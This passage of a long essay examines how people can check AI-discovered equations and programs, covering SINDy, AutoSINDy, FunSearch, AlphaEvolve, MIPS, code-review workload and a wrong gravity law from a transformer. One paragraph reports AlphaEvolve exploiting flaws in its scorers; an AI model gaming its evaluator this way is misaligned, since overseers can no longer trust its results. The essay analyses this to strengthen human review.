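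According to *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026), a common compromise is to start with low-degree polynomials and add terms until the model is accurate. This is sensible, but the search stops at the first library that fits well, and that library may not contain the true equation's terms. For the enzyme, adding s³ and s⁴ would keep improving the fit without ever producing the ratio.

### Fields and noise

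The concentration in a stirred flask is the same throughout, but the temperature along a metal rod can differ from point to point, and its rate of change depends on how it varies along the rod. Laws of this kind are partial differential equations (PDEs). One example is the heat equation, u_t = c·u_xx, where u is the temperature, u_t is its rate of change in time, and u_xx is its second derivative along the rod.

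Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016) extended SINDy to these laws in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*. Their method, PDE-FIND, adds spatial derivatives such as u_x and u_xx to the library, along with products such as u·u_x. Every measured point in space and time supplies one row of the regression. The fit also penalises large coefficients slightly, which steadies it when terms are correlated, and then the cycle of deleting and refitting goes on as before. (For fields with several components in three dimensions, the library grows very quickly.)

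On simulated data from seven well-known equations, PDE-FIND identified the right terms every time, even with up to 1% added noise. Its coefficients were much less reliable. With 1% noise, they were off by an average of 0.8% for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, but by 70% for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which contains a fourth derivative.

Rudy and colleagues also describe a case in which preferring fewer terms leads to the wrong law. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, u_t + 6u·u_x + u_xxx = 0, describes long waves in shallow water. One solution is a single hump that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. But any shape moving at speed c also satisfies u_t + c·u_x = 0, which has fewer terms, so a sparse regression on one hump returns the simpler equation. More measurements of the same hump would not help. Data from two humps of different heights rule out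 the simpler equation, because taller humps travel faster and no single value of c fits both.

Noise does so much damage because SINDy needs derivatives, and estimating them by subtracting nearly equal measurements magnifies the measurement errors. In *AutoSINDY*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) found that for a simple oscillator, 1% noise in the states produced a 45% error in the estimated derivatives, and 5% noise produced a 224% error.

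The weak form of SINDy gets round this by not differentiating the data. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth bell-shaped function φ(t), which is zero outside a short window of time, and integrates over the window. Integration by parts gives

∫ φ · (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) · x dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, a known function without noise. Each row of the regression comes from a window instead of a single moment, and the random errors within the window partly cancel. However, *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (Dooley, Bartók and colleagues, 2026) compares the weak form to a filter that removes high frequencies, and such a filter removes rapid changes whether they are noise or real.

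An ensemble version of SINDy draws many random samples from the data, runs SINDy on each, and keeps the terms that appear in most of the results. Terms that fit only noise should appear less often. But every run uses the same library of candidate terms, so agreement between runs can't reveal a term the library lacks.

A newer method, described in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters* (Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara, 2026), limits false terms by comparing each candidate with a synthetic "knockoff". The knockoff has the same correlations with the other terms but no connection of its own to the system's behaviour. The method keeps only candidates that outperform their knockoffs. Under stated assumptions, this bounds the expected share of false terms among those kept, and the full method found the right terms for three PDEs despite 50% noise. Thanasutives and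 colleagues caution that in a real discovery, nobody can generally confirm that all the true terms were kept.

### Decisions made before the regression

Dooley and colleagues write that choosing a library "shifts the burden of modelling from equation derivation to library design". People in fact make at least four decisions before the regression starts:

- **Variables.** Somebody decides what to measure. In the Oregonator test, SINDy failed when it had only two of the three concentrations, even with a library that went up to degree eight.
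- **Library.** Somebody decides which terms are possible, as in the enzyme example.
- **Threshold.** Somebody decides how small a coefficient has to be before SINDy deletes it. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing several thresholds on held-back data and stopping where extra terms no longer add much accuracy.
- **Coordinates.** Somebody decides how to combine the measurements into the quantities that appear in the equations. Planetary orbits are simple when measured from the Sun and complicated when measured from the Earth.

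The threshold can delete a term that is essential to the physics just because of the units chosen. In the Lorenz system, the coefficient of xy is 1. If someone recorded all three variables in units a thousand times smaller, the coefficient would become 0.001, and a threshold of 0.1 would delete the term. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) therefore recommends rescaling the library terms when their sizes are very different.

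Choosing the coordinates can be most of the discovery. The most impressive result in the original SINDy paper concerns the wake behind a cylinder, where a steady flow breaks up into regularly alternating vortices. The equations of fluid flow multiply at most two velocities together, but the growth of these vortices seemed to follow a law with cubic terms, and experts took about 15 years to explain why. SINDy found equations of the right form from simulation data, with no terms higher than quadratic.

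But the simulation described the flow with 292,500 numbers, and the team first reduced these to three coordinates. Two came from a standard compression method. The third, the "shift mode", came from the 2003 paper in which experts had solved the puzzle. SINDy found the relationship between the three coordinates, but the experts had already worked out which coordinates to use. SINDy also needed data from the period before the vortices settled into their regular pattern. When the team left that period out, SINDy returned the misleading cubic law.

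### When a network chooses the coordinates

For a new system, nobody may know the right coordinates. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) uses an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find them. An encoder compresses the measurements into a few numbers, which serve as the coordinates, and a decoder rebuilds the measurements from those numbers. The network is trained both to rebuild the data accurately and to produce coordinates whose rates of change follow a sparse equation. At regular intervals during training, small coefficients in that equation are deleted, as in SINDy. People still choose the library and the number of coordinates.

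The team tested this by hiding the three Lorenz variables in 128 mixed measurements. They trained the network ten times on the same data from different random starting points. Two of the models had seven terms, two had ten, one had eleven, and five had fifteen or more. All ten left less than 1% of the variation unexplained, and the ten-term models had the lowest error. Even the seven-term equations didn't look like the Lorenz system until the team rescaled and shifted the variables, which they could do because they already knew they were looking for that system.

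In another test on a spiral wave, three of the ten models described a linear oscillation and six described a nonlinear one, with similar errors. In a third test on simulated video of a pendulum, five of the ten models found the correct equation. All these tests used data that were almost free of noise, and Champion and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires such data.

An equation is much harder to inspect when its coordinates come from an opaque network. In the Lorenz test, the sparse equation has seven terms, but the encoder that defines its variables has about 10,000 parameters. A reader can solve the equation but can't tell what the first variable measures or what units it has, and must run the encoder to find its value in a new experiment. The claim therefore isn't an inspectable output, because testing it requires part of the system that produced it. As Champion and colleagues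 point out, the encoder may also fail on data far from its training set, although researchers can retrain it on such data while keeping the equation fixed.

Vinuesa and colleagues are less worried about this, arguing that a small set of learned coordinates is meaningful and interpretable even when the network behind it is complicated. Three coordinates are easier to plot than 128, but researchers still don't know what each one represents. A better answer, which Vinuesa and colleagues also mention, is to find a short formula for each coordinate in terms of a few of the original measurements. If the pendulum's learned coordinate turns out to be its angle, for instance, researchers can write the law in terms of the angle and discard the network.

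### Letting a search write the library

Basiri and Nicholson try to automate the library instead. Their method, AutoSINDy, has three stages:

1. PySR, the symbolic regression program, searches for formulas on three random samples of 400 data points each. AutoSINDy keeps every formula on the Pareto fronts, including the less accurate ones, since a poor formula may contain a correct term.
2. It splits the formulas into separate terms and sorts them from simplest to most complicated. It then drops any term that is almost proportional to a simpler one already on the list.
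3. The weak form of SINDy chooses from the terms that remain and fits their coefficients.

They tested it on six simulated systems at eight noise levels, from zero to 20% of each variable's standard deviation. Each combination was repeated 20 times, so every method had 960 trials. Standard SINDy and the weak form used an "enriched" library of polynomials up to degree three, plus their products with sines and cosines, which gives 50 terms for a system with two variables.

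One of the six systems was the Van der Pol oscillator, which first described electrical circuits that oscillate by themselves:

dx₀/dt = x₁

dx₁/dt = μ(1 − x₀²)x₁ − x₀.

The right-hand sides contain 6 operations when multiplied out. The equations from standard SINDy had a median of 274, too many for anyone to read usefully. AutoSINDy's median was 8, which is the count for a model with exactly the true terms. That count is 8 rather than 6 because the software writes out coefficients even when they equal one.

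The figure of 274 is a median over all the noise levels, with one threshold for all six systems. The true terms are all polynomials, so an analyst who began with a small polynomial library would probably have done much better. The figure mostly shows how much worse the results are when the analyst doesn't know which terms to include.

PySR on its own also produced equations with a median of 8 operations, the correct number for this system, but it left out the −x₀ term in 116 of 160 runs, and none of its equations predicted well enough to pass the main test.

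To pass that test, a model had to predict the derivatives on a new, noiseless trajectory with an R² above 0.99. The study also scored each model's terms by dividing the number of true terms found by the total number of terms found, missed and wrongly added, so a model with exactly the right terms scores 1.

| Method | Passed the derivative test | Mean term score | Simulated the new trajectory with R² of at least 0.99 |
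|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 0.78 | 65.8% |
| AutoSINDy with the original SINDy fit in stage 3 | 75.5% | 0.65 | 52.7% |
| Standard SINDy, enriched library | 45.0% | 0.23 | 15.2% |
| Weak-form SINDy, enriched library | 25.9% | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| PySR alone | 22.3% | 0.49 | 6.6% |

The second and third rows use the same fitting procedure with different libraries, so the better library accounts for the rise from 45.0% to 75.5%. The weak form added another 14 points with a good library but did badly with the enriched one. At the highest noise level, AutoSINDy still passed in 67.5% of trials, while standard SINDy never did.

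A model could pass the test with the wrong equation. One system, a modified Lorenz model, contains the term x₁·sin(x₀ + x₂), which was not in the enriched library. Standard SINDy therefore could not produce the true equation, but it passed in 70.6% of its runs by combining other terms. AutoSINDy failed differently on an oscillator whose damping term is x₁·cos x₀. The swings in the training data were small, so the cosine stayed close to 1, and in 118 of 160 runs the second stage kept the simpler x₁ instead. Of those 118 wrong models, 117 passed.

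Basiri and Nicholson chose the variables and the operators, so their description of the method as needing no prior knowledge of a system's mathematical form is too strong. They let PySR use addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and cosines, which are enough to write all six test systems. AutoSINDy likewise could not have found the enzyme law without division. All the data were simulated, and the method has not yet been tested on data from a real experiment.

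### A list that a reviewer can contest

The library is SINDy's most useful feature for oversight because it is a readable list of the terms the developer considered possible. A specialist can object to it without understanding the regression. For example, a biochemist who saw only 1, s and s² in the library for an enzyme would ask why the reaction rate never levels off. An opaque neural network has no such list, and symbolic regression has only an implicit one, determined by its operators.

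The reviewer can also test the objection by rerunning the fit with different libraries. In the AutoSINDy study, standard SINDy took a median of 0.65 seconds on a laptop, so for systems of that size a reviewer could try a thousand libraries in about eleven minutes. There is some reason to believe in a term if it stays in the equation when the reviewer adds plausible alternatives, changes the threshold and leaves out parts of the data. If it drops out as soon as an alternative is added, the data are probably not enough to distinguish the two terms, and the developer needs to run an experiment that can.

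Reviewers should be as suspicious of a short library as of a long one. A developer who includes only the terms of a favourite theory will get that theory back with fitted coefficients, and the result will look like a discovery. In the submission, developers should therefore explain why they left out the obvious alternatives, state the threshold and define each coordinate. When a program such as AutoSINDy writes the library, the reviewer also needs the terms it dropped as near-duplicates, because x₁·cos x₀ would have been among them.

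## Can people check a program when no formula will do?

Symbolic regression and SINDy produce equations, but some scientific results are procedures, such as a recipe for building a large object out of small ones or for setting up an experiment with any number of particles. A program can express these procedures because it can repeat steps, choose between cases and store earlier values. The averaging loop that gave the pendulum's exact period was a small example.

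A neural network is also a program, a fairly short loop of multiplications and additions with perhaps a billion constants. A rule that accepts programs therefore has to limit their length, counting their constants as part of that length, or it will accept the neural networks it was meant to exclude.

### Rice's theorem

Short programs can be hard to understand. One starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The program fits on four lines, yet mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that it stops for every starting number.

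In 1953 Henry Rice proved that this kind of difficulty is general. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it doubles its input. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program P finishes, by checking a new program that first runs P and then doubles its input. The new program doubles its input only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

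The theorem rules out any method that works for all programs, but people can still check particular programs. If a program always stops and has a limited number of possible inputs, a computer can try them all. Formulas have a similar limit, since no general method can decide whether two formulas are equal when they may contain functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values.

Spot checks are more reliable for short formulas than for programs. If a short formula is right at twenty well-chosen points, it is probably close to right between them. But a program can contain a branch that runs on one input in a billion, and twenty tests will almost certainly miss it.

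### Programs with a scorer

Google DeepMind's FunSearch mostly avoids this problem by looking for programs whose output is easy to check. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a group of points, no three on a line, in an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis. Lines can wrap around the edges. The four-dimensional case is the card game Set, where the largest group of cards without a "set" has 20 cards. Mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

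The team wrote a scorer, which measures the cap set a program produces, and a skeleton, which adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch then repeated these steps:

1. It chose two earlier functions, favouring high scores and short code, and put them in a prompt.
2. The language model wrote a new version.
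3. The scorer ran the new version, and FunSearch discarded it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.
4. Surviving functions joined one of several separate populations. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each from a good function in the other half.

In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a cap set with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. People can check the record without reading the program. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair, exactly one other point would complete a line. A laptop can quickly confirm that none of those points is in the set.

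Reading the program was useful for a different reason, which is that it helped the researchers narrow their search. The functions were only a few lines long, and in a related problem the researchers noticed that one of them treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The set it built stayed the same when the coordinates within any group were rotated. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which made much larger cases feasible. The original program had raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. The upper bound is 2.756, so the problem was still far from settled. The set behind the 2.2202 bound contains 237,984 vectors, and nobody would have spotted the symmetry by looking at a list of them.

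FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger space that a later item might fill. With 100,000 simulated items, the new rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the usual one. The result here is the program itself, and no quick calculation can confirm that it will work on real deliveries. But a reader who understands the rule can guess where it would help less, such as when many tiny items arrive to fill the gaps.

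### Longer programs

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user provides a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in two modes. In search mode, each program is a search routine with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised routines, which the team found hard to interpret. In generalizer mode, one program has to solve the problem at every size, and its score is an average over many sizes.

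The general programs taught the experts more. One problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, on a grid with p positions per axis, where p is prime. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds small Kakeya sets in three dimensions for every p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another AI system, Deep Think, worked out from the program that the sets have

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

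points, and proved it. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points on the grid. In this case the program was a step towards a formula. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction used surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand and got a better result than AlphaEvolve had, which Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote up separately.

AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scorers. A scorer might test a condition that should hold everywhere, such as "this function is never negative", only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve could find functions that broke the condition between those points. Reviewers should therefore read the scorer before the program, because the scorer is usually shorter and a mistake in it can invalidate every result.

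In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Their results give some idea of how much of a long program is worth reading. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical constants. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had already deleted. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one and had 70% more numerical constants.

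Many of those constants probably mean little. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of its whole run. When they repeated the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, they almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. A reviewer who looks for scientific meaning in every line of such a program will waste a lot of time.

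The starting program can matter as much as the search. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) points out that two of these systems, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, began one set of programming problems from solutions that another AI agent had written. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) changed the search by letting the agent run experiments on a program between evaluations. On twelve equation-discovery problems, it recovered the true structure more often than the same system did without experiments.

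### One program for a family of experiments

Earlier software from Mario Krenn's group could design a quantum optics experiment to produce one particular state, but physicists had to work out how to extend the design to more particles. In 2024 the group trained a language model to write a Python program that takes a number N and returns the design for the Nth member of a family of states.

Making the training data took little computation, because calculating what an experiment produces is much easier than designing one. The group generated random programs, calculated the states their experiments would produce, and trained the model to work backwards from the first few states to the program. Physicists can then test a program by simulating larger cases that the model never saw. The group found general designs for some families of states from condensed-matter physics that previously had none.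 A loop in the program shows what to add to the experiment for each extra particle, whereas readers would have to find that pattern themselves in a list of separate designs.

A program that reproduces experimental results may be harder to interpret than one restricted to a known form. In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) had an AI agent experiment on simulated physical systems and submit a model of each. For some systems it could write any Python function, while for others it had to choose from a broad class of models fixed in advance. They note that models from the fixed class tend to be more interpretable but require some prior knowledge. People can check either kind of model by comparing its predictions with new experiments, which is a better test than reading the code.

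### Programs as models of behaviour

In psychology, a program can be a hypothesis about how someone reached an answer. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to write programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose between uncertain rewards. The programs predicted these choices better than the leading models scientists had written.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model started from a correct program for the puzzle and proposed changes to a few lines. The team kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid the person had drawn.

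This gave 8,246 programs, which reproduce 49% of the wrong attempts. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, these programs had an average of 19% fewer lines than the correct ones. Because the method can shorten programs but never lengthen them, the team also ran it on correct answers, where the reduction was only 5%. The reduction for wrong attempts was larger on puzzles that were harder to describe, with a predicted value of about 6% where the correct program had 7 lines and 16% where it had 28. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. By reading and running the programs, the team found evidence that people often settle for a simpler rule that is partly right.

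The evidence about any one person is weaker. A typical wrong answer matched the output of two different programs, and both can be readable. To choose between them, a researcher would have to give the same person another puzzle for which the programs give different answers. Every search also began from the correct program, so it would probably miss a person who had a completely different idea. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the programs don't describe how people arrived at their rules.

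### Extracting a program from a network

In all these cases, software wrote the program from scratch or by editing another one. MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Opening the AI black box*, instead extracts a program from a trained neural network. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as their memory. MIPS works as follows:

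1. It looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the network in a simpler form that behaves the same way, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It runs the network on many inputs and records the hidden states, which often fall into tight clusters. An "integer autoencoder" labels each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. It makes a table of how the labels change with each input, uses symbolic regression to find short formulas for the table, and puts the formulas inside a loop.

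Suppose the hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so the autoencoder rewrites them as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The network has been storing the whole number k. If the hidden state has several numbers, its values form a grid of points that may be stretched and tilted, and the same idea applies.

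MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers or keeping a running total. The team had already removed tasks its networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this success rate covers only extracting programs from trained networks. The programs are roughly 10 to 17 lines long.

The program for binary addition is easy to follow. One of its variables holds the carry, as in addition on paper. Experts learned how the network adds, but they learned nothing new about addition. The program takes two strings of ten bits, so a computer can test all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove the program correct.

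Other programs are correct but confusing. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number it reads, and reports 884 minus the result. The team shows two programs for the sum of the last five numbers. One stores the five numbers and adds them. The other mixes five variables with constants such as 480 and 472, in lines like "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". Working through the algebra shows that it gives the same sums. Both programs have about 14 lines, so a limit on line count would not distinguish the readable one from the confusing one.

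Some of the 30 failures happened because noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table. Others happened because the network stored a continuous quantity, for instance when it had to report which number had occurred most often.

Small recurrent networks suit this method because everything they remember has to pass through one hidden state. In these tests the hidden state never needed more than 81 numbers, and for 16 tasks it needed only one. Transformers, which most language models use, can look back at every earlier item in the input, so their working memory grows with the input and no single small state contains all of it. According to a summary of the work of Michaud and colleagues, the hidden states of transformers also don't cluster as neatly. MIPS therefore shows well what a readable extraction would look like, but it is weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a large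 language model.

### Comparing the outputs

| | Symbolic regression | Sparse identification | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | A relationship between measured quantities | How a system changes over time and space | Procedures with loops, branches and memory, including one procedure for a whole family of cases |
| What people must supply | Data, variables, allowed operators and a scoring rule | Data, variables, coordinates, a candidate library and a threshold | Examples or a scorer, and often a starting program or skeleton |
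| Typical length | One line | A few terms per equation | 10 to 20 lines for FunSearch and MIPS, up to hundreds for AlphaEvolve |
| Main failure | An accurate formula with the wrong form | A wrong equation because the library lacks a true term | A program that exploits the scorer, or fails on cases nobody tested |

### Who will read the programs?

Checking programs takes skilled people, and AI is already producing code faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

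The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that a company can manage with less human review than before, at least for a while. But He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture every defect or incident, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

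Reverts would be an even worse measure for scientific code. Developers revert a change when someone notices it broke something, and commercial software has customers who complain. A scientific program with a sign error may run smoothly and produce a publishable number. In 2006 the biologist Geoffrey Chang discovered that a program his laboratory used had swapped two columns of data, which led to the retraction of five papers on protein structures. The earliest had appeared in 2001, and he found the error only because another laboratory published a conflicting structure.

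Human review hasn't declined as clearly everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

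If reviewers are scarce, they shouldn't spend equal time on every program. A cap set needs almost no review time, because a computer can check the set itself. The scorer for an AlphaEvolve run needs careful reading. A program that is itself the scientific claim, such as a model of how people reason, also needs careful reading if no easy test can show that it is wrong.

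## What can people check in a formula, and do they catch its errors?

Reviewers who can't keep up with programs may still have time to check formulas, because a trained reader can test a short formula by hand in minutes. It is less certain that readers do this or notice the errors.

### Six checks on a wrong law of gravity

Under Newton's law, two bodies attract each other with a force F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a different law out of a neural network that they had trained on simulated orbits:

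F = k · m₁ · e^(−r), where k is a constant.

This law is short, and it looks plausible because the force grows with mass and fades with distance. A physicist could check it as follows, taking m₁ as the planet's mass and m₂ as the star's:

- Units: An exponent has to be a pure number, but r is a length. The simulations measure distance in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the law really contains e^(−r/a), with a equal to 1 AU. Nothing makes that distance special in other solar systems.
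- Limiting cases: The force goes to zero as r grows or as m₁ shrinks, which is right. But it stays the same as m₂ shrinks to zero, so an empty point in space would attract a planet as strongly as a star does.
- Symmetries: Moving or rotating the whole system changes nothing, which is right. Swapping the two bodies should also leave the strength of the force unchanged, but here it turns k·m₁·e^(−r) into k·m₂·e^(−r).
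- Conserved quantities: A planet circling a fixed star would keep its energy and angular momentum, as it should. But if the law gives the pull on each body from that body's own mass, the two pulls don't cancel. A pair of unequal bodies would then accelerate through empty space with nothing pushing it.
- Singularities: These are points where a formula becomes infinite or undefined. The wrong law has none, while Newton's has one at r = 0, so the wrong law does better on this check.
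- Behaviour outside the data: If k is chosen so that the two laws agree at 2 AU, they stay within about 1% of each other from 1.8 to 2.2 AU. At 30 AU, where Neptune is, the wrong law gives less than a billionth of the true force.

The missing m₂ alone makes the law wrong, and a reader could notice the omission in several ways. The units are a reason for suspicion but not proof of an error, because some real forces do have a built-in length. For example, the force that holds protons and neutrons together fades roughly exponentially with distance.

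These checks depend on what the reader already knows. Before 1957, most physicists expected the laws of nature to be the same in a mirror, and a reviewer applying that symmetry would have rejected the correct law for radioactive beta decay. A failed check on a new law therefore calls for an experiment, unless the principle it violates is very well established. (Where a theory has explicit axioms, a computer can sometimes also test whether a formula follows from them.)

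A formula also earns no credit for passing a check that the search had already enforced. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, used PySR to extract a formula for the internal energy of the gas in a simulated giant star:

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²,

where P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed of the gas towards or away from the centre. They validate the second term by noting that ρv² has the same units as pressure. But they had told PySR to penalise inconsistent units so heavily that almost any formula it returned would have passed. Correct units also don't settle whether the term belongs there, since internal energy by definition leaves out the bulk motion of the gas.

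A limiting case was more useful in Internò and colleagues' simulation of a supernova, where PySR returned E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2). Under this formula, the energy could never exceed 0.35, however high the pressure rose, whereas the energy of an ideal gas is proportional to its pressure. The researchers rejected the formula as spurious.

### Accurate orbits and absurd forces

The wrong law of gravity came from a side experiment. Vafa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict orbits from the geometry of ellipses, without a theory of forces, and a network might do something similar.

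They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of the positions of up to ten planets and their star. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

To find out what was behind these predictions, the team looked at how the network generalised from a little new information:

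1. They listed the quantities that determine an orbit's future in Newton's mechanics, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these are the system's state.
2. They invented 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. In every task, the right answer was a simple function of the state.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task, meaning that they trained it a little further.
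4. They compared the copies' answers on new orbits. If the network relied on the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers from task to task, and orbits in different states should not.

The network did badly on this test. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then tested forces directly. They fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems of one star and one planet, and ran PySR on 1,000 of its predictions. They did this five times with different samples and got five different laws:

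| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A reader can reject these formulas by inspection. None of them contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. The law from sample 4 would switch between attraction and repulsion every 3.14 AU, and the one from sample 1 is undefined at 0.24 AU. The errors didn't come from PySR, which recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the team replaced the network with a simple model that used the true state.

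This failure didn't show in the orbit predictions because a network can continue a curve without working out any forces. A simpler check had already revealed a problem: when the team plotted the predicted forces for our own solar system, they were poor. The formulas also showed that the errors didn't follow one consistent alternative to Newton's law. A network that had learned a single wrong law should have produced the same wrong formula each time.

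But PySR returns a formula for any numbers, including erratic ones, so it would be a mistake to read its formulas as the network's theories of gravity. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation settings, cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) is practically a constant, because every planet had less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. In that sample, PySR had apparently found nothing much better than a constant.

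### Did the test damage the network?

Internò and colleagues think the fine-tuning was at fault. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On new systems, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

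The formula extracted from the readout contains 1/r² plus a leftover term. It is much closer to Newton's law than nested cosines are, but it still differs from that law because the 1/r² term contains neither mass.

They attribute the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five absurd formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew those stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

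Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In the supernova simulation, the network had not learned to predict the gas well, and the readout's average error for the energy was 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, but Internò and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network learning the new task from scratch.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another cause. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

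Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates in a simplified version of the problem, and varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | How well the activations encode the ellipse (R²) | How well they encode the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only two, it had to work out the force. The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would have picked the one further from Newton's law. (Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law from a network, but only after building his second and third laws of motion into it.)

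A reviewer who only has to judge the force law can ignore this dispute, because the law is wrong whichever step caused the error. But the dispute matters to anyone who uses a formula as evidence of what a network has learned, because the formula depends on the network, the fine-tuning and the symbolic regression.

### Do people use what they can see?

Requiring inspectable formulas as a form of oversight assumes that a reader who can see a formula will use it to catch mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

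The participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple additive model. The model used either two features of a flat or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Except for one unusual flat, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

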